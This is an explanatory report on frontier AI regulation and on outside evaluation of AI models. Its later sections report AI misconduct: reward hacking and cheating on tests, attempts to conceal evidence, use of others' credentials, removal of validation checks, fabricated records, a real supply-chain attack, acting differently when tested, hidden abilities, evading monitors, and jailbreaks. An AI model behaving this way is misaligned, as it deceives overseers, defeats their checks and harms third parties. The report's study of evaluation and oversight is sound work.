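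If the most capable models kept needing ever larger training runs, a compute threshold would still catch them, though it would miss low-compute copies of last year's models. This pattern seemed to hold until recently, but an article on measuring progress, published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives evidence against it. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, often much less, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both set their thresholds at 10^26.

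The 10^26 line still works in part. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning. That makes it comparable with the threshold in California's SB 53, which also counts computing used to modify a model. But a reply to the post notes that "most" allows for the possibility that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above the line. If they are, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53. However, the law requires release documents only for new frontier models, so a strong Claude model below 10^26 would not trigger them.

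Kaplan expects the problem to get worse. He thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even if it didn't limit the speed of its research.

Since June, Anthropic has favored a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said this might affect Anthropic more than most rivals because the company believes it trains models more efficiently, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. That slightly weakens the charge that Anthropic writes rules to suit itself, though the company can easily afford to comply. The efficiency claim is also hard to check because laboratories usually keep their training figures secret.

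If the computing needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, lowering the computing threshold tenfold makes up for only about 15 months of progress. To keep covering models of the same ability, a regulator would have to cut the threshold sixfold every year, and each cut would bring in more developers whose models are large but mediocre.

Rules may work better if they consider a company's research as a whole. Kaplan still regards computing as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories use huge amounts of it on experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, whatever the size of the final run. A threshold on research spending should therefore stay useful longer than one on a single run. Anthropic's test requires a developer to meet both a compute threshold and a spending threshold, so high spending cannot make up for low compute. If Congress let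 very high research spending count by itself, the rules would cover Cedar.

### Reviews, rulemaking and duties that arrive in stages

A capability threshold would not need to be recalculated as training gets cheaper. Anthropic says it may make sense to add one over time. But by the time someone has tested a model, training is over and the developer's staff may already be using it. A compute threshold is more useful as an inexpensive early filter, with capability tests for the models that exceed it.

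Anthropic wants a government agency to review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, with input from industry, academia, government bodies and civil society. The agency could also make detailed rules as the technology changes. US agencies ordinarily add detail to statutes through rulemaking. Congress sets the goal and the limits, and the agency writes the technical requirements, which it can revise without a new act of Congress.

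Duties can also be phased in. Anthropic concedes that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist, so nobody could supply thorough outside assessments if a law required them on its first day. It proposes that developers test their own models from the start and engage at least one qualified outside evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The six-monthly risk reports would become more frequent if progress sped up. A government agency could eventually supplement or replace the private evaluators.

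Six months is optimistic for building a new profession. If there are still only a few qualified evaluators when the duty begins, developers will compete for them, and evaluators with many clients waiting are likely to do shallower work. Starting the duty only once there are enough qualified evaluators would avoid this, but it would give developers a reason to hope that the number stays low. A fixed date at least puts pressure on everyone to train evaluators.

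### Making new models wait

All these devices try to speed up the rules. The alternative is to slow the models until the checks catch up.

Recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Companies have for years used models in harmless ways, such as writing code that filters data or making calculations on their chips more efficient. In the most extreme form, a model would build its successor, which would build another, without any human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and he calls it dangerous for any company to try. A ban on all use of AI in AI research would prohibit the harmless uses too, but a ban on only the most extreme form might apply too late.

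To get around this, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Researchers would have time to study each new model before developers used it to design the next, and successive models would arrive more slowly.

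Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, although safety and security work may go ahead. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve.

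In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates how long these measures would delay AI progress, using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He generously assumes that every developer starts the 60- to 90-day wait in January 2027 and applies it to every small improvement. In the model, the wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delays them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week training delay pushes dangerous abilities back by only two or three days because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay.

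These are medians of very wide distributions, and a reader who doubts the forecasts of automation should doubt the delays too. But there is reason to expect short delays, because researchers keep working under a waiting rule, though always with AI that is two or three months out of date.

Lifland supports the waiting period and wants a longer one. The mathematician Olle Häggström is much less patient. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He likens the 14-day wait to slowing down to 85, while he wants to stop the car. For the sake of argument, he assumes six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Even if research stopped completely during each wait, the total delay would be twelve weeks.

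Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the company is waiting. Anthropic set the original date for the training run, announced the delay, and will decide when its security is good enough to proceed. It also decides which work counts as safety research and so is exempt from the 14 days. The criticism is fair, and Amodei has written that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. There is some evidence that the delay is real, since Anthropic had already disclosed it in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A legal waiting period would be easier to check if embedded evaluators could see which jobs had used the new model.

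A developer could also avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, because the wait applies only to a model with "significantly greater" abilities. Lifland's estimates assume that the rule closes this loophole. If it doesn't, the delay would be shorter than he estimates.

### Tying the pace to the safeguards

A waiting period lasts as long for a well-understood model as for an alarming one. Amodei's fifth principle would instead adjust the pace to the danger by blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

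OpenAI has proposed something similar. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word or word fragment in text it has not seen. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives the company's own loss figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for models with transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Under his plan, developers would agree on limits and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, one milestone might be a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

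Perplexity covers a broad range of abilities with a single number, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Ordinary benchmarks become useless once models score nearly full marks, a problem perplexity has so far avoided.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki dated 4 December, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902), so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Yet o3 was the more capable model, scoring 149 points to GPT-4.5's 137 on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmarks, as 机器之心 reports.

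Kaplan also worries about how developers would respond to such a limit. They could make the loss look worse, for example by changing the last stage of training. This would cost them almost nothing, because customers pay for the finished model and never see the loss. They might also train smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. His evidence for this is preliminary. In Anthropic's automated tests, misbehaviour fell steadily from its smallest recent model to its largest, but the largest was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only for that reason.

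Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with benchmarks of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI is speeding up research. This is more sensible than relying on a single number, but much harder to write into a statute, because someone has to decide what to do when the measures disagree and how strong a safeguard each ability requires. Lifland thinks such disputed judgements are unavoidable at present. He would rather cap the computing that a company uses for AI research, which regulators can measure without settling what makes a model safe.

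### What if China does not slow down?

The most influential objection in Washington is that American rules do not bind Chinese laboratories. Amodei partly agrees. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes him as saying that the lead of US companies limits how far democracies can slow down, because a longer delay would let projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party overtake them. He says that lead is rarely more than six to twelve months.

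On these numbers, it appears that the waiting period wouldn't use up the US lead, because Lifland estimates a delay of only two to five months. But the delay is a forecast and the lead is a guess, and the margin is small if the lead is really six months. Lifland thinks the US can't solve the problem alone, because making very capable AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead. He would pause research as soon as possible to show China that the US is serious, try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown, and resume only if that failed.

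Amodei instead proposes lengthening the lead. According to The National, he wants Congress to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, block Chinese access to foreign data centres, and protect model weights from theft. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, doubts that this would be enough. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, nobody had a clear answer beyond "larger". The waiting period is also meant to restrain some of the ways to enlarge the lead, such as faster self-improvement in American laboratories.

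Anthropic's own figures also complicate the plan. If a developer can train a frontier model with less than 10^26 FLOP, it needs fewer chips to keep up, and backslashN worries that clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough. Chip controls would still slow research into efficient methods, which takes a great deal of computing, but they would do less to slow a laboratory that learns those methods from others.

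China's progress is a serious reason to be careful with long delays, but a weak reason to oppose disclosure and testing, which take little time from a developer that already tests its models.

### Who gets to change the rules?

Under these proposals an agency would make most of the important decisions. It would review the thresholds, decide which models are significantly more capable, lengthen the wait and judge whether safeguards are adequate. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Le Pogam complains that the essay dwells on making AI trustworthy but offers no way to keep the regulator's officials honest, although they could shut a model down.

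A yearly review gives lobbyists a yearly opportunity to influence the rules, and only the largest developers can afford to send experts to every one. The agency would also depend on those developers for its facts. Until Kaplan's article, public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude were generally too high, so officials who relied on them would have thought the 10^26-operation threshold was working better than it was. Politicians can also put pressure on the agency.

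Anthropic's June framework addresses the problem by offering several limits on the agency, which lawmakers could combine. The agency might have to go to court to impose any penalty. It could act only on violations listed in the law, such as a missing report or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe, and never on its own view of the risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and a developer could challenge its decisions before a judge on a fast schedule.

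Rulemaking adds a more general protection against favouritism. A US agency that wants to change a rule must normally publish a draft with its reasons, invite comments from anyone, respond to the important ones, and defend the result in court if someone sues. Companies can still influence the outcome, but a favour to one of them is much harder to hide, and rivals and critics have a chance to challenge it.

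These protections take time. If a rule takes a year to finish, the computing power needed for a given ability may fall sixfold before the rule takes effect. An agency that can act only against a fixed list of violations would also have to wait for Congress if a new kind of danger appeared. A sensible compromise is to require more procedure where a mistake would do more harm. If the agency sets a reporting threshold too low, a few extra firms fill in some documents for a year, so it should be able to lower the threshold quickly. Blocking a model can cost a company billions, which justifies a slower process with a judge.

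Congress could also decide in advance what happens when the agency does nothing. The statute might lower the compute threshold by a set factor each year unless the agency justifies a different figure through rulemaking. The rules would then tighten on schedule even if lobbying delayed the agency. The factor would be a guess, and the agency would sometimes have to correct it. Amodei's waiting period works somewhat like this, because he would let the agency lengthen the wait but does not propose letting it go below the starting figure. Industry pressure could stop the agency from lengthening the wait, but eliminating it would require a vote in Congress.

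## What do outside evaluators test, and what can the tests show?

Capability thresholds, waiting periods and powers to block dangerous models all depend on someone finding out what a new model can do. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure how much software work OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do on its own. It got three estimates, the largest more than twenty times the smallest, and considered none of them robust. METR published enough detail for outsiders to follow the attempt step by step.

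### One evaluation from start to finish

Whether a model is safe is too broad a question for a test. METR asked whether Sol could fully automate AI research, and whether it had reached the level of self-improvement that OpenAI's safety framework labels "Critical". It focused on the model's abilities and mostly set aside alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developers intend. METR thinks the risk of a catastrophic loss of control is limited today mainly because models lack the ability to cause one, though it expects alignment to matter more as they improve.

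Under a standard non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk.

Evaluators then try to draw out a model's full ability, a process they call elicitation. An agent needs a harness, the software that lets it run commands, read files and try again after an error. A poor harness can make a strong model look weak, so OpenAI gave outside testers a guide to setting up Codex, its own coding tool.

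METR ran Sol on a suite of software tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. For each task, METR estimates how long a skilled person would need. It runs the model on all the tasks and fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as they get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of four hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that would take a person four hours, however quickly the model works.

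Sol's cheating made this hard to measure. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had run on its standard harness.

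The score then depends on how the evaluator counts the cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on six and fails two. Its score is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if cheating counts as success. If the evaluator drops the six tasks, the model has solved two out of four, but four tasks are too few to show much. METR's results for Sol varied in the same way.

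| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so the middle estimate is almost useless. Counting cheating as failure is fair for measuring whether the model did the work, but it probably understates what the model could have done, since it might have completed the same tasks without cheating.

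METR had no reliable measurement of its own, so it judged the risk from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the Critical threshold. These conclusions are plausible, but they rest on the developer's numbers and an extrapolation, which is weaker evidence than many readers would expect from an independent evaluation.

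METR also described bad behaviour, some of it from incidents that OpenAI had reported, including attempts to get another instance of the model to conceal evidence. METR found this partly reassuring, reasoning that since OpenAI had caught and shared these faults, it would probably catch worse ones too. But the failure of clumsy concealment is only modest evidence that skilful concealment would fail. METR added that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. It then wrote a public summary, which OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve.

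Some tests measure partial progress. For its 2026 evaluation of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, CAISI used ExploitBench, a benchmark that records the milestones a model reaches on the way to a working exploit. If a model gets most of the way, its successor may succeed, and a pass-or-fail result would not show that risk.

METR's summary describes no attack on Sol's safeguards, which evaluators often test separately. UK AISI's red-teamers, who act as attackers, look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, and record how long it takes to find one. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, though every system the institute tested remained vulnerable. Several hours of expert work will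 deter casual users but will hardly stop an organised group, and others can use a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it.

### What does a clean result prove?

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 300 tasks that it could finish faster by disabling its own monitoring, and the model never does so. If it actually disabled monitoring on 1% of such tasks, the chance of seeing no cases in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The result therefore makes a rate above 1% unlikely, but it is compatible with almost any lower rate.

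If n independent trials produce no failures, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is close to 3/n when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean independent trials | Failure rate could still be about | Failures in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Up to 10,000 |
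| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | Up to 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But a model that fails one task in a thousand would pass the 300-task test about 74% of the time, and it would fail about a thousand times in a million tasks.

The formula also assumes the trials are independent, which they often aren't. An evaluator may write 30 scenarios and run each ten times. If the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, the 300 runs carry about as much information as 30, and the limit rises from 1% to about 10%.

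A bigger problem is that the rule applies only to tasks like those in the test. Real users ask for things that no tester imagined, their sessions run longer than the tests, and attackers look for inputs that work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every possible environment, so developers rely on proxies. The company also monitors its models in real use, but its researchers may use them differently from other people, and its monitors may miss misbehaviour.

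How much this matters depends on the failure. Ten thousand mildly misleading summaries are a nuisance, while one theft of a model's weights could be a disaster. Other safeguards can reduce the damage. A monitor that caught 99% of those summaries would let a hundred through. That would cut the damage by 99% only if the missed failures were no worse than the caught ones, and a model trying to avoid detection would break that assumption.

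Evaluators can find rare failures by searching for them. OpenAI gives AI "auditor agents" a lot of computing power to change tasks and environments, watch how a model responds and adapt the next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Such a search can show that a failure is possible far sooner than random trials can. But the auditor steers the model towards the failure, so evaluators also need ordinary trials to estimate how often it happens.

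### Models that recognise a test

Even 300,000 trials without bad behavior would prove little if the model behaved well only because it had noticed the test. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, and in 96% of episodes the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the institute's findings. Anthropic's automated audit came closer to measuring whether the model acted on that possibility. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, the audit found signs in 43% of transcripts that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The figures for three other recent Claude models were between 32% and 36%.

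These numbers come from a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In it, cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without such estimates, a reader who learns that 43% of the transcripts are suspect can't tell whether to expect better or worse behaviour in real use.

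In the best measurement so far, all six models studied did worse at heeding warnings in a safety test than in comparable real sessions on Codex, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the November study, by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, against 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Apollo Research (2026) warns of the opposite risk, that a model capable of both deception and recognising tests could look harmless in evaluations and act differently after release.

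The models' understanding of the test's aim seems to have mattered more than whether they noticed the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning named the correct aim, respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it named the opposite aim, resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. Presumably a model on guard against planted instructions mistakes a genuine warning for one.

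OpenAI adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for ranking them. But the study covered only six models, and its test cases only approximately matched real ones. It also provides little evidence about deception, since a deceptive model would have a reason to do better in the test than in real use.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and take the real world for a test. During a UK AISI hacking evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation, trying to reach them through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-ran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also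 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with other companies' models.

The team recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible, particularly because some models say they are in a simulation even in deployment, as *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* notes. Under this rule, developers could not dismiss a bad result because the model "knew" it was being tested. But the rule does not help evaluators interpret good results, which developers use to argue that a model is safe to release.

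Evaluators can make good results more believable in several ways, though none is a complete solution. One is to build more realistic tests. OpenAI, for example, replays real conversations with identifying details removed and has a second model simulate the responses of any tools the agent uses. But small inconsistencies in those responses can reveal the simulation, and an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

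Evaluators can also watch real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors must sample a model when it doesn't think they are looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random sampling cannot reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, which is a reason to sample real use and also test for problems in advance. Transluce has also shown that who is asking can matter. On the same tasks, answers tended to be more cautious when the model believed it was talking to AI company employees, though the effects were small on average.

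Apollo's preferred solution is access to a model's internals, which can reveal that the model recognises a test even when it never writes this down. An evaluator with this access can also steer the model's internal activity to make it less inclined to treat the situation as a test, then see whether its behaviour changes. This comes closest to measuring what Cheema asks for, but it requires far more access than an API provides.

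### Abilities that testers miss

Success on a capability test shows that a model can do something, but failure may only mean that the testers used a poor prompt or gave the model too little time, or that the model refused. Sol's cheating hid its abilities in another way, because nobody learned whether it could do those tasks without cheating. METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. Apollo raises a more worrying possibility, that a model might deliberately hide what it can do.

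Evaluators respond by asking for what the developer's own staff have, namely versions of the model that don't refuse requests, its raw reasoning and the developer's advice on setup. Comparing scores with the developer also helps, because if the company's staff scored much higher, the outsiders' elicitation was poor. But the company's staff may not have found the model's limit either, and customers will have months to improve on both results. A cautious evaluator should therefore treat a score as a lower bound on what the model can do, and be reluctant to clear a model that comes close to a threshold.

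### Tests that models outgrow

Tests can also have the opposite problem, when a model is too capable for them. Counting Sol's cheating as success put it beyond 270 hours, well outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding the cheating removed all the data from several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR has published work titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. This is easy to believe, because developing a task that would take an expert a month requires a lot of expert time, and a new model may be able to do the task within a year.

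Evaluators keep building harder tests. UK AISI has done so for hacking since 2023, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview continued the trend of improvement on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a hidden string, and improved significantly on simulated multi-step attacks. Evaluators can also measure a model's effects instead of its performance on tasks, as METR did with the pace of Anthropic's development. Models can't reach a top score on such a measure, but the wide range of METR's estimate shows that it is still imprecise.

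Alignment tests can become unreliable without anyone noticing. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. A rising score may therefore reflect either better alignment or better test-taking.

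### AI systems that read the records

A single agent can produce a record far longer than a tester has time to read, and an evaluation may include hundreds of runs, so evaluators use AI to search the records. Using this method in tests on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved an exercise by finding the answer online, and one in which its o3 did. From the final scores alone, these cases would have looked like hacking ability.

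CAISI sorts such cheating into two kinds. In solution contamination, a model gets information that gives away the answer, as GPT-5 did. In grader gaming, it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring. CAISI also found models that crashed servers with generic denial-of-service attacks, which flood a machine with traffic, instead of exploiting the weakness the exercise was about.

METR's three answers for Sol show why a detector's mistakes matter. Every instance of cheating that the detector misses counts as a success and raises the measured time horizon. On an alignment test, a missed instance makes the model look better behaved than it is.

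Models' written reasoning, which makes many cheats easy to spot, is also becoming less dependable. Steinhardt told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they recognised the person they were talking to, and that with newer models this "is actually no longer visible". *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports from UK AISI's pre-release testing that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well.

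Evaluators can test an AI monitor by deliberately attacking it and counting what it misses, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. People can also read a random sample of the records that the AI has passed as clean. The rule of three applies here as well, so finding no problems in 300 records still leaves room for a miss rate of about 1%. Developers can help by not punishing models in training for what they write in their reasoning, because a model that is punished this way may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. METR credited OpenAI with this restraint in its evaluation of Sol. In October, METR also urged developers to treat the tools that record and display what agents do as security-critical, since AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

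### Assessing the company as well as the model

METR's answer to many of these problems is to broaden its assessments beyond a single model at release. It wrote in the Sol evaluation that it is "impossible to validate" in traditional pre-release testing whether models are only getting better at evading their monitors, because an evaluator would need deep access to internal systems. In a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risks at several companies. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the breadth and depth of this work allowed it to bound the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR considers periodic assessments like this much more promising for misalignment than tests of a single model at release.

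METR has since proposed ways to keep the public better informed about the danger that developers lose control of their models. In July, for example, it outlined the questions that an outside investigation of a misbehaving agent should answer, the access investigators might need and how they should share their findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the steps as examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Transcripts show what an agent did, and the training conditions may explain why, such as when the developer rewarded agents for finishing tasks without checking how they did it.

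Apollo has spelled out what an alignment assessment would have to establish. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) concentrates on subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developer's control over it or its successors. It wants developers to be able to defend four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
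- The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
- Monitors would notice reasoning about subversion if it occurred.

An outsider with only API access can examine the claim about evaluations in depth, but examining the others requires training records, logs of internal use and the monitoring system itself. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) therefore recommends access equivalent to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators start with three areas: how a company monitors its agents, what its security controls let the agents do, and how well the models are aligned. They want the work to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Chiodo considers access to people more important than access to documents. He says an auditor with a million documents and nobody to ask about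 them is no better off than one with nothing.

Few evaluators have worked like this so far. For their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Reviewers in that position can find a gap in an argument, but they can't check whether its factual claims are true.

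Embedded evaluators could check many of a developer's claims, although their evidence would have the same weaknesses as evidence from any other test. Nobody can read every log of a model's internal use, so a claim that the model never attempted subversion is only as reliable as the monitors that searched those logs. An assessor would do well to test the monitors first.

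## How independent are the evaluators?

Embedded evaluators depend on the companies they examine for building passes, computers, the logs they read and often permission to publish what they find. How far this compromises them depends on who chooses the evaluator, who pays, and what the evaluator may see and publish. Doing well on one of these does not make up for failing on another. For example, an evaluator who has seen everything is not much use to the public if the company edits the report.

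The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in ran into several of these problems. OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research. Reuters reports that they planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They could not read all the transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones.

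OpenAI then redacted non-public information from their report. The investigators also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's feedback. They stood by their findings, said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. A better contract would not have removed this pressure, because OpenAI and its rivals could still decline to invite anyone next time.

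### Levels of access

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary that separates three things evaluators often get too little of: access to the model, information about it, and time.

The arrangements in use in 2026 fall roughly into five levels.

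| Level | What the evaluator can use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | The released model with its safeguards on | Anyone with an account |
| Early access by API | The finished model before release, sometimes without safeguards and with its raw reasoning | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Internal documents | An unredacted risk report, and sometimes answers to questions | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
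| Limited work on site | Selected models, records and staff, for a fixed period | Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI |
| Employee-like access | Most internal systems and staff, except for listed categories | METR at Anthropic |

At both of the last two levels, the evaluator works inside the company. Employee-like access lets the evaluator open any document outside the excluded categories, while limited access requires the evaluator to ask for anything the company hasn't already shared. Evaluators can't ask for a document they don't know exists, so with limited access they would miss things they would find with employee-like access, such as an engineer's offhand message about a monitor that keeps crashing.

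The time evaluators have matters as much as their rank on this scale, because a short visit with excellent access can still leave most of the records unread. Three people spent six days on site for the Hugging Face incident, or at most 18 working days in total. Apollo's terms at OpenAI provide for six people for four months, or about 500 working days if they work full time.

### METR at Anthropic

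Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Outsiders who have seen the evidence can instead publish reasoned conclusions about it. The company compares this with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks but concedes that the parallel is imperfect; most importantly, a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

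Clubic, a French technology site, gives the fullest account of the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Customer data, legally privileged exchanges and the models' architecture (how they are built internally) are off limits. Anthropic fears architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other developers, but says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when they really matter. METR keeps the team separate, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

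Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

METR is so far the only evaluator with these rights. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. Those in the top tier also get employee-like access. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will then consider giving it more access.

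### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its programme a month later and split the work among four organisations, each with its own terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements in enough detail to compare them with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
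|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | "Ongoing", in Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
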